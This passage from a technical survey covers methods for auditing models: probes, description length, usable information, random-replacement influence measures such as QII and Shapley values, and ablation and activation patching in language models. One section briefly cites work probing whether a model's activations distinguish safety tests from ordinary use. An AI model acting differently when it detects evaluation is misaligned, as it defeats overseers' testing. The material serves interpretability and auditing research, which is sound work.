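The variational code instead transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Both codes gave similar results on ELMo. On its lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on part of speech (93.7%). Under the online code, however, the control labels took 302 kilobits and the real ones took 173. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on this layer, eight were more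 accurate on the control task, but all ten gave shorter description lengths for the real task.

Description lengths are comparable only when they are computed on the same labeled cases. With more cases, the extra bits needed while the predictor learns are spread over more labels, so the average number of bits per label falls. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

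### Usable information

Xu and colleagues build the probe's limits into the definition of information. They start with a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Z|U) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees U, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can achieve without U. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(U→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|U)

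If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals Z's variance multiplied by the share of that variance that U explains. When U is a single number, that share is the squared correlation from the previous section.

In the earlier example, a blood pressure reading is −1, 0 or 1, and patients are ill exactly when it is not 0. A linear probe on the reading can do no better than predict a two-thirds chance of illness for everyone, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer squares the reading, a linear probe can predict illness perfectly, and the usable information rises to 0.918 bits, while the mutual information stays at 0.918 bits throughout.

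On average, a linear probe's held-out score is a lower bound on the usable information for linear probes, which is at most the mutual information. An auditor who reports the type of probe therefore makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information estimated from a sample converges on the true value as the sample grows, provided that V is not too complex. For linear predictors of a numerical Z, their bound on the error depends on the size of the vectors and weights, not on the number of dimensions. The bound is loose, however. When the vectors and weights have length at most 1, it guarantees with 90% confidence an error below about 0.45 bits for 10,000 cases and about 0.05 bits for a million. They also report that, in their experiments, usable information worked better than mutual information for finding which variables in a dataset depend directly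 on each other.

### Untrained networks and the input text

A probe may also succeed because of the network's architecture, even if the network is untrained. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo nine numbered sentences and added a vector, with four times the norm of a typical activation vector, to the activations of one sentence. They then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Chance accuracy was 11.1%. The probe reached 99.1% on the released model, but it reached 37.2% on the same network before training, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. Even with random weights, the network carried some information about the location to the end of the prompt.

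The input can also serve as a baseline. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with ELMo's word vectors alone, which ignore context, and with a copy of ELMo that kept the word vectors but had random weights above them.

| Task | Word vectors alone | Random layers above them | Trained layers above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462 kilobits) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
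| Relation between two things in a sentence | 55.8% (15.9) | 69.1% (11.8) | 75.2% (8.8) |

The figures in brackets are description lengths under the online code. For part of speech, training improves accuracy by only about two points over random layers but cuts the description length by a third. An auditor who saw only the 97.8% accuracy might attribute the association to training, when it comes mostly from the words themselves.

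Some recent papers use more specific baselines. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model will follow the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflict. It compares the probe with a classifier that uses only recorded facts about the prompt, to test whether the activations contain more than a copy of the input's features. *Excess Separability* requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

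### Confounds

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. If most of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and most of the ordinary prompts are not, a probe can score well by detecting multiple-choice questions. When *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on pairs that separated format from purpose classified 7.2% of the rewritten prompts as tests and still recognized casually worded tests.

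The first probe did find an association, because format predicted purpose in its training data. But the association disappeared in a different population of prompts, as happened with the lender that moved to a second city. Confounds matter most when an auditor wants to use a probe on new data or claim that the activations represent Z itself.

Topic can cause the same problem. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' queries, contrasts queries about liver metastases with queries about parking. These differ in so many ways that a probe could predict the grade from the topic alone. The researchers therefore paired queries with different grades on the same topic, and kept each cluster of topics entirely within the training, validation or test data.

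A similar problem arises when training and test cases come from the same source. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes on activations from 20 fine-tuned models to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned. Activations from the same model appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have identified the individual model instead of the concept. Putting all of each model's activations in either the training data or the test data would rule this out.

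Researchers can also design a control task around a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state leads to success on a question. Success rates vary with the state's position in the text, so a probe might be detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detected more than position.

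When a researcher can measure the confound W directly, conditional usable information is a more general solution. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information about Z that a predictor can use beyond what W provides. To estimate it, the researcher trains one probe on W alone and another on W and the activations, then subtracts the second probe's held-out cross-entropy from the first's. If W is itself a proxy for Z, this measure can hide an association that matters, as conditional mutual information can.

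### Predicting activations from properties

Ordinary probes do not measure how much of a layer is devoted to a property. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) studied wav2vec2, a neural network that processes speech. Linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Each figure comes from the best layer for that task and weights every label equally. These accuracies cannot show which property matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels.

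Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of prediction. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts the activations from known properties: the sound's acoustic features, the speech sound, the speaker, the grammar and the words. They trained it on 80% of about 230,000 short frames of audiobook recordings and tested it on the rest. The score is the share of variance in the activations that the regression does not explain. They removed one group of properties at a time and refitted the regression. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond the others.

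In the original wav2vec2, removing the acoustic features or the speech sounds increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did, even though the speaker was easier to decode. In the top layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, the properties together explained almost all the variance, but without the speaker they explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers with better than baseline accuracy, although speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

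The method also helps separate the effects of correlated properties. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar might only be detecting words. Removing grammar from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance even when the words remained, so grammar explained some variance that the words did not.

The comparison between properties is not entirely fair, however, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. Shen and colleagues represented words with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the same number as for the acoustic features, the measured contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original value. They consider comparisons of the same property across models more reliable. Their regression also detects only linear relationships.

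An ordinary probe measures how well U predicts Z, and an encoding probe measures how well Z predicts U. The normalized measure of Datta and colleagues requires both. But a property that accounts for a tiny share of a layer's variance can still determine the output, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

### Limits on estimating large mutual information

All of these methods avoid estimating the full mutual information, which is difficult to do from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples, with N at least 50, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

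The proof relies on the fact that a small sample from a very large set rarely contains repeats. If N samples are all different, they could have come from a set of unlimited size or from one with some multiple of N² members. A distribution over the smaller set has entropy of at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that is safe for every distribution therefore has to allow for the samples having come from the smaller set.

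With a million samples, the most mutual information one can certify is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the general problem, which is that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. This can give realistic values for large mutual information, but the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

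This limit matters for an auditor measuring how much information a whole layer shares with the input or with another layer, which could be hundreds of bits. It does not affect a yes/no target variable, which can share at most one bit with anything. For such a target, the harder problem is to show that the information is absent. Suppose the activation vectors never repeat, and Z follows a fixed but patternless rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each vector. Then U determines Z, but the labels in any sample look like coin tosses. Without assumptions about which rules are plausible, an auditor cannot distinguish this case from independence with any amount of data.

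## Measuring influence by random replacement

To measure influence, an auditor must first choose a new value for the quantity being changed. A yes/no condition has only one alternative, but a postcode or a weighted sum has many, and some would change the output more than others. Random replacement takes the new value from another case drawn at random from the same population, so common values come up more often than rare ones. Datta, Sen and Zick call their measures based on this operation Quantitative Input Influence, or QII.

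### Replacing an input

To measure the influence of one input, the auditor draws two cases independently and replaces that input's value in the first case with its value from the second, leaving all other values unchanged. The auditor then compares the model's output on the altered case with its output on the original. QII is the resulting change in a statistic of the model's outputs, and the auditor chooses the statistic to suit the question.

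To explain one person's result, the auditor asks whether the model still returns the answer that the person originally got. The influence is then the probability that the replacement changes the answer. Averaging over the population gives a single number for the input:

influence = probability that the output changes when the input takes its value from another, independent case

Datta, Sen and Zick compared this number with measures of association. They trained four kinds of model on each of two datasets, once with gender as an input and once without. For a logistic regression that predicts income from US census data, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, as it must when the model does not receive gender as an input. In a second experiment, they gave people random postcodes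 and made the model reject every woman in some of them. As they increased the share of postcodes where the model rejected every woman, the influence of gender rose almost linearly.

The statistic can also be the gap between two groups' approval rates, which helps to find the inputs that cause a disparity. In an income model, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. In a model that predicted arrests, a history of drug use was correlated with race, but replacing it at random widened the gap between races, so the model's use of drug history was narrowing the gap.

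The replacement does not have to be random. To explain why one applicant succeeded and another did not, the auditor can give the second applicant the first one's values.

### Replacing an intermediate quantity

Datta and colleagues extend the method to quantities inside a model by splitting the program into two parts. The first part computes U from the input X, and the second part computes the output from X and U. The auditor runs the first part on a second case, X′, to get a new value of U, then runs the second part on the original X with this new value:

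influence of U = Pr( output(X, U(X)) ≠ output(X, U(X′)) )

Since X stays the same, an input that feeds both U and some other step keeps its original value in the other step, so the result measures only the effect that passes through U. If the same expression appears several times in the program, as often happens in a decision forest (a model that combines many decision trees), the auditor can replace every occurrence together.

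In the running example, U is 1 half the time, so a value from another case differs from the original half the time. The output of U AND V changes only when U changes and V is 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The output of U XOR V changes whenever U does, so the influence is 0.5, although this output is independent of Z.

U's measured influence depends on the choice of statistic. The first model outputs 1 for 24% of cases with Z = 1 and 6% of cases with Z = 0. Replacing U at random makes both rates 15%, so U's influence on the gap between the groups is 0.18. The second model outputs 1 for half of each group both before and after the replacement, so U's influence on the gap is zero. The replacement changes half of the second model's individual outputs, but the changes cancel out within each group. An auditor looking for masked proxy use should therefore count individual changes.

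### The ceiling on influence

The output can change only if U changes. If U takes each value u with probability p(u), two independent cases share that value with probability p(u)², so

influence ≤ 1 − Σ p(u)²

The ceiling is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.75 for the four equally likely purchases in the retailer examples. U's influence reaches its ceiling only if every change in U's value changes the output. The second retailer's advertisement depends only on which pair of products the purchase belongs to, so the purchase has an influence of 0.5.

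For a condition that is true in 1% of cases, the maximum influence is 1 − 0.99² − 0.01², or about 0.02. Suppose a shop shows an advertisement to everyone who buys a brand of vitamin that 1% of customers buy, and to nobody else. The purchase completely determines who sees the advertisement, but its influence is only 0.02, because in most pairs of customers neither bought the vitamin. To reach an influence of 0.1, the level that Datta and colleagues found in their relatively strong example of proxy use, a yes/no condition has to be true in between 5.3% and 94.7% of cases.

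An auditor can correct for rarity by dividing the influence by its ceiling, which gives the probability that the output changes when U does. This is 0.3 for U AND V, and 1 for both U XOR V and the vitamin. The corrected figure describes how the model treats a change in U, while the original also depends on how often U varies in the population. Alternatively, the auditor can average only over the customers who bought the vitamin. Replacement removes their purchase 99% of the time, so their average influence is 0.99.

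### Numerical outputs

When a model returns a number, such as an insurance premium, almost any replacement will change it slightly, so the probability of a change is uninformative. Yeom and colleagues use the average squared change instead. The two measures are equal when the output is always 0 or 1, because the squared change is then 1 if the output changes and 0 if it does not.

In a linear model, the average squared change has a simple form. Let the output be

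Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

and let a component P be a sum that contains some share, from none to all, of each term. The rest of the output is R = Ŷ − P. If P takes the value P′ from an independent case, the output changes from P + R to P′ + R. R cancels, so the change is P − P′. The two values have the same average, so the average squared change is the variance of their difference:

E[(P − P′)²] = Var(P) + Var(P′) = 2 Var(P)

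Replacing the entire output with another case's output would give 2 Var(Ŷ) by the same argument. Dividing one by the other puts the influence on a scale where the whole model scores 1:

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Yeom and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, variance is the only measure of influence that is never negative, is positive for any component that varies, and adds up across uncorrelated components.

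The ratio can exceed 1 because the parts of a model can offset each other. Suppose a car insurer's premium has one term that rises with age and another that falls with years of driving experience. The age term has a variance of 4, the experience term has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5 because older drivers usually have more experience. The variance of the premium is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the age term has an influence of 2 and the experience term 0.5. Giving a driver someone else's age term produces, on average, twice the squared change in premium that giving the driver someone else's entire record does. This is because the driver's own experience doesn't offset the change in the age term.

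Squaring the change loses its direction. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, keep the sign to explain individual film recommendations. They measure how much a predicted rating would rise or fall, on average, if one feature of the film, such as its genre, took a random value. The result is in stars, which users can easily understand. But signed changes are less useful for a whole population. In a linear model they always average to zero, because the replacement values have the same average as the originals.

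### The total-effect index

Engineers and statisticians had a similar measure long before QII, in a field called sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, reviews the two main indices. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that Xᵢ explains by itself, Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y). The total-effect index is the share that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed:

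total effect = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

It therefore includes any effect that Xᵢ has in combination with other inputs.

Analysts can estimate the total effect by replacing Xᵢ with an independent draw and dividing half the average squared change in the output by the output's variance. The change is halved because the average squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is twice its variance. This is the same calculation as the normalized squared change above. It equals the total effect if Xᵢ is independent of the other inputs, because the original and replacement values then both come from the distribution of Xᵢ given those inputs. The standard method estimates both indices for all p inputs from N(p + 2) model runs, where N is the number of cases in each sample. With 20 inputs and 1,000 cases, that is 22,000 runs.

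U and V are independent in the running example, so U has these values:

| Model | Probability that the output changes | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| U AND V | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| U XOR V | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

For the AND model, the total effect is much larger than the probability of a change because it is divided by the output's variance, which is small since the output is usually 0. For the XOR model, U explains none of the output's variance by itself, so an auditor who used the first-order index would miss its influence.

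When inputs are correlated, the index and the replacement measure differ because the index uses only the variation that Xᵢ still has once the other inputs are known, while random replacement uses all of Xᵢ's variation. If the two terms of the insurance premium are normally distributed, the total effect of the age term is 0.875, compared with 2 under random replacement. The index cannot exceed 1 because fixing some inputs cannot, on average, increase the output's variance.

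A related measure is permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the cases and records how much the model's prediction error grows. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected growth in total squared error on the fitting data is twice the input's squared coefficient times the sum of the input's squared deviations from its mean. This is 2 Var(P) summed over the cases, where P is the input's term in the model. For other models, the two measures can differ because an input can change a prediction without making it less accurate.

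### Replacements that create impossible cases

Randomly replacing a quantity breaks its links to the rest of the case. This separates gender from lifting ability in the moving company's model, but it also produces cases that could never occur. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) gives the example of a medical model that has to classify pregnant men.

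The effect on the measured influence can be large. Suppose a lender's form asks for both age and date of birth, and the model's only rule is to reject any application in which they conflict. If everyone fills in the form correctly, the model approves everyone. But if an auditor replaces each applicant's date of birth with another applicant's, the model rejects nearly all of them, so the measured influence is close to 1. This correctly describes the rule, which would catch anyone who lied about their age, but it is misleading as a description of what determines the model's decisions about real applicants.

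A learned model poses a further problem because it has seen no examples of impossible cases, so its answers to them may be arbitrary. If half of a hospital's patients are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant, replacing pregnancy status at random produces a pregnant man in 5% of draws. Those answers alone could give pregnancy an influence of up to 0.05. The title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* states this objection, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that such errors affect every non-trivial measure of variable importance. They propose three alternatives that keep altered cases closer to the data, including a version of "knockoffs", synthetic inputs that imitate the correlations among the real ones.

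The usual alternative is to draw an input's new value from cases where the other inputs are similar. For example, a model has two inputs, A and B, which have the same probabilities as U and Z in the running example and so agree in 80% of cases. The model returns A and does not use B.

| | Overall replacement | Replacement given the other input | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (used) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
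| B (not used) | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Drawing A from cases with the same B reduces A's influence, because the new value usually equals the old one. If the two inputs agreed in 99% of cases, the influence of A would be only 0.02. If they always agreed, it would be zero, and the auditor would find that neither input influenced a model that returns one of them.

Both kinds of replacement assign B no influence, because changing only an unused input cannot change the output. B is wrongly assigned influence when the auditor keeps B fixed and redraws the other inputs from their distribution given B, as the first-order index does. Knowing B makes one value of A more likely, so B appears to explain 36% of the output's variance. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues against conditional methods for this kind of reason.

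B's first-order index is also larger than its total effect, which is zero. This cannot happen with independent inputs. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (Lamboni, 2022) constructs indices for dependent inputs in which the first-order value never exceeds the total effect. *Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs* (Liu and Choe, 2018) separates an input's "full" contribution, which includes what it shares with other inputs, from its "uncorrelated" contribution, which excludes the shared part. In this example, A would have a full contribution of 1 and an uncorrelated contribution of 0.64, while B would have 0.36 and 0.

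Sliwinski and colleagues avoid impossible cases by never running the model on new inputs. To explain one person's result, they compare that person with everyone else in the dataset. A feature gets more credit if people with higher values of it tend to get the same result, and less if they tend to get a different one. The method is useful when the auditor has only records of past decisions. But two models that give the same answers on those records get the same scores, even if one uses gender and the other uses lifting ability.

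Overall replacement is the best choice for an auditor who wants to know whether this model uses a quantity, because it assigns zero influence to unused inputs and still detects a used input that has a near copy. The auditor should still check how much of the result comes from impossible cases. In the hospital example, the auditor could replace pregnancy status only among women and see whether the influence changes.

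### Copies that hide each other

Overall replacement can also miss a dependence when several quantities in a model carry the same information. Suppose an insurer's model uses three conditions: whether the customer is over 65, whether the customer was born before a certain date, and whether the customer is retired. Half of the customers are over 65, and for each customer the three conditions are either all true or all false. The insurer refuses a customer if at least two conditions are true. Replacing any one condition never changes the decision, because the other two still match. Each condition therefore has an influence of zero, although the decision depends entirely on age.

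Changing one input can also have no effect when the inputs are not exact copies. Datta, Sen and Zick describe a model that accepts only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age or income alone has no effect, but changing both does. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data, no single input had any influence on the result.

Their solution is to replace several inputs at once, taking all the new values from the same second case. This preserves the relationships among the replaced inputs, so it creates fewer impossible cases. Replacing all three of the insurer's conditions gives an influence of 0.5, the same as for a single fair coin that determines the decision.

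For joint replacement, the auditor must decide which quantities to replace together. A model with 20 inputs has over a million possible sets. A large set will almost always have some influence, and an unused input can belong to an influential set. To find out what one input adds, the auditor can subtract the influence of a set without it from the influence of the same set with it. This difference depends on the set. For one of the insurer's conditions, it is 0.5 if the set already contains exactly one of the others and 0 otherwise.

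Replacing an intermediate quantity sometimes solves the problem. The result of the insurer's vote is a quantity inside the model, and replacing it gives 0.5. The problem remains when a model uses related quantities in separate places and no single step combines them. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many different proxies with weak individual influence could have a strong influence together. Their method would miss these, and finding them would mean searching a much larger set of combinations.

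### Sharing influence among several quantities

The Shapley value, which appeared earlier as a rule for dividing credit, can be computed by replacing the inputs one at a time and recording how much the joint influence rises at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average rise when it is replaced, taken over all possible orders. For the insurer's three conditions, the joint influence is 0 after one replacement and 0.5 after two or three. Each condition raises the joint influence only when it is replaced second, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

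Datta, Sen and Zick chose this rule because it is the only one with these three properties. Inputs with interchangeable effects get equal values, the values add up to the joint influence of all the inputs, and an input that adds at least as much to every set of inputs in one situation as in another gets at least as large a value in the first. If the replacement values come from the overall population, an unused input gets zero.

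They used the Shapley value to explain how the model classified individual people in the census data. One was a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344, whom the model classified as having a low income. This was surprising, since only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The inputs that contributed most to the result were his marital status, his relationship to others in the household and his education, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected.

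The main practical difficulty is the number of model runs. The auditor usually can't compute every set exactly, so has to sample them. In Datta, Sen and Zick's tests with 37,000 samples, the average influence of the inputs took 0.85 seconds to compute for a logistic regression, and Shapley values for an individual took 6.85 seconds. For a kernel support vector machine, which is slower, the times were about 5 minutes and 42 minutes. Methods that condition on the values of other inputs take more computation because, as Lamboni explains, they also need the distribution of the output given every subset of the inputs. These methods can also give credit to unused inputs again. If the auditor uses them to divide the output's variance in the earlier example, B gets 0.18 and A gets 0.82.

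Another cost is that averaging removes information about how the inputs work together. Compare the insurer's three identical conditions with three independent fair coins that also decide by majority:

| | Three copies | Three independent coins |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one | 0 | 0.25 |
| Replace two | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Replace all three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The two models have identical Shapley values, although their replacement results clearly differ. Each copy's value also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five copies it would be 0.10, so an auditor with an influence threshold of 0.15 would report the proxy with three copies but miss it with five.

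How to weight the sets is also a choice. The Banzhaf index, another rule from the study of voting power, weights every set equally and would assign 0.25 to each of the three copies. Datta, Sen and Zick acknowledge that such choices are partly normative.

An auditor interested in a single target variable, Z, may not need to divide the influence. It may be enough to replace all the quantities strongly associated with Z together, which takes one joint replacement instead of a search through every set. In the insurer example, the auditor would replace all three age-related conditions and find the influence of 0.5. This shortcut can fail if some relevant quantities predict Z only in combination, because the auditor would have no reason to include them.

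## Measuring influence inside neural networks

Random replacement works inside a neural network much as it does in any other program. The auditor lets the earlier layers compute an activation vector *a*, overwrites it with a new vector, and runs the rest of the network. The vector *a* can be a whole layer's output, a single unit's activation, or the output of an attention head (a part of a language model that copies information between words).

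Researchers replace activation vectors in several ways, each of which tests something different. In the table, v is a unit vector that gives a direction in activation space, and μ is the average activation vector.

| Operation | New activation vector | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What does the network output if this part contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | μ | What does it output if this part takes its average value for every case? |
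| Resampling ablation | a(x′), from a random case x′ | How much does the output depend on having this case's value instead of another's? |
| Activation patching | a(x*), from a chosen input x* | Does this part carry the difference between the two inputs to the output? |
| Removing a direction | a − (v·(a − μ))v | Does the output depend on the position of *a* along v? |
| Shifting along a direction | a + cv, for a chosen number c | How does the output change as *a* moves along v? |

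### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Swapping a unit's value for another it normally takes and setting it to zero can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the unit affects the output. Suppose a unit always outputs 9 or 11, and the next layer depends only on whether that value is above 5. Swapping 9 for 11, or 11 for 9, has no effect because both are above 5, but setting the unit to zero changes the next layer's result in every case.

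Mean ablation avoids this error because the mean is 10. But suppose another unit outputs −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer checks whether the value is far from zero. The mean is 0, which the unit never outputs, so mean ablation always makes the check fail. Resampling changes nothing in either example because it uses only values that the unit outputs.

Resampling is random replacement under another name, so the new value may conflict with the other activations.

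### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a less arbitrary way to choose the new value. They distinguish two reasons why a replacement can damage a model's output. "Deletion" means that later layers lose information about the case. "Spoofing" means that the new value gives them false information, so they treat the case as a different one or as a combination that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage:

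a* = the constant c that minimizes the average of L(output(x, c), output(x))

Here output(x, c) is the network's output on x when c replaces the activation, and L measures how far that output is from the original. The value a* is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation must therefore come from spoofing. In the two examples above, constants of 10 and 1 do no damage.

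In a linear model with squared error, the best constant is the mean, which gives a loss of Var(P) for a component P, half the 2 Var(P) from random replacement. The difference was larger in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Li and Janson gave it prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it completes with "John". Across components, the loss from optimal ablation was a median of 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zero ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods measured therefore came from spoofing.

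Optimal ablation cannot remove all spoofing. On the lender's form, for example, any constant date of birth would conflict with most applicants' ages. Optimal ablation also measures how well the network could perform without a component, not how often the output would change if the component took its value from another case. For the vitamin that 1% of customers buy, the best constant is "did not buy". Using that constant changes the advertisement for 1% of customers, while random replacement changes it for 2%.

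### Patching from a chosen input

Activation patching lets an auditor test one difference between two inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The auditor runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The auditor then runs the second prompt again, replacing one activation with the one saved from the first prompt. If the output is now "Paris", that activation carries enough information about the landmark to determine the answer.

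The choice of prompts determines which property the experiment can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation locates the activations that carry the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that carry the landmark. Patching an activation that is the same for both prompts has no effect, even if the answer depends on it. An auditor studying a variable Z should therefore choose inputs that differ in Z and in as little else as possible.

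The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose a network computes A AND B, and both are 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Copying A from the altered run into the original run changes the output, so A is necessary for the original output. But copying A from the original run into the altered run doesn't change the output, because B is still 0. For A OR B, only copying A from the original run into the altered run reveals its influence.

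Real networks contain OR structures, in which copies of a component mask each other's influence. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does the task. In one earlier study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured influence of the original head was only about 30% of its contribution.

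Some researchers add random noise to the words that matter instead of choosing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found evidence in GPT-2 small that this disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On ordinary prompts like the one about Mary and John, the heads that copy the correct name put 58% of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, the heads' attention shifted to match. When they added noise instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. They recommend swapping words where possible.

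### Changing one direction

A property may occupy only one direction within an activation vector, such as the direction of a linear probe's weights. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product v·a gives the position of the activation vector a along it. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, 1), then v·a = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from a leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a dot product of zero with v. Subtracting 5.2v instead changes the position along v from 2.6 to −2.6. Neither subtraction changes the part of a at right angles to v.

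After one direction is removed, a new probe may still find the property in the remaining directions. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compares several ways to deal with this. INLP trains a linear probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activations to the side of each probe's boundary that corresponds to the other value of the property.

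Researchers also use directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) remove a set of these directions, called features, by multiplying each one by its strength in the current case and subtracting the result from the activation vector.

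When researchers train a direction to have a large effect, they may exaggerate the influence of the activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains how this can happen through attention. If a head gives a word an attention weight of 0.001, the word's attention score has to rise by about ln(1/0.001), or 6.9, before the weight becomes large. A trained direction can raise the score that much even when copying the entire activation from another real input does not. An auditor should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

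### Measuring the change in the output

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers use three main measures of how an intervention changes them:

- The **flip rate** is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes.
- The **logit difference** is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. The effect of the intervention is the change in this number.
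- The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares all the probabilities before and after. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible words, where p is a word's original probability and q its new one.

Counting changed answers and averaging the change in logit difference can rank two quantities differently. Suppose a model answers "True" to ten statements. The logit for "True" exceeds the logit for "False" by 0.2 on five of them and by 4 on the other five. Ablating quantity A lowers this difference by 0.4 on every statement, which changes five answers to "False". Ablating quantity B lowers it by 3 on the five confident answers and doesn't affect the rest, so no answers change, but the average drop is 1.5.

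| | Flip rate | Average change in logit difference | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 50% | 0.4 | 0.011 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Ablating A flips the five close answers, so A ranks first by flip rate. Ablating B reduces the model's confidence much more but flips nothing, because the confident answers still have a logit difference of 1. The KL divergence can also disagree with the logit difference. If ablating a third quantity lowered the logits of both "True" and "False" by 10, their difference would stay the same, but the model might answer with another word.

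The choice of measure has changed conclusions about real models. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, then compared the effects of patching at different words. The total effect at the subject's last word was 1.74 times the effect at its middle words when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" advises against using probability as the metric, because it can miss components that make the correct answer less likely. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, altering the prompt had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so restoring a component's original activation could lower it by at most 0.03. The difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names has no lower limit, and measuring it revealed an attention head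 that made the correct name less likely, which probability had missed.

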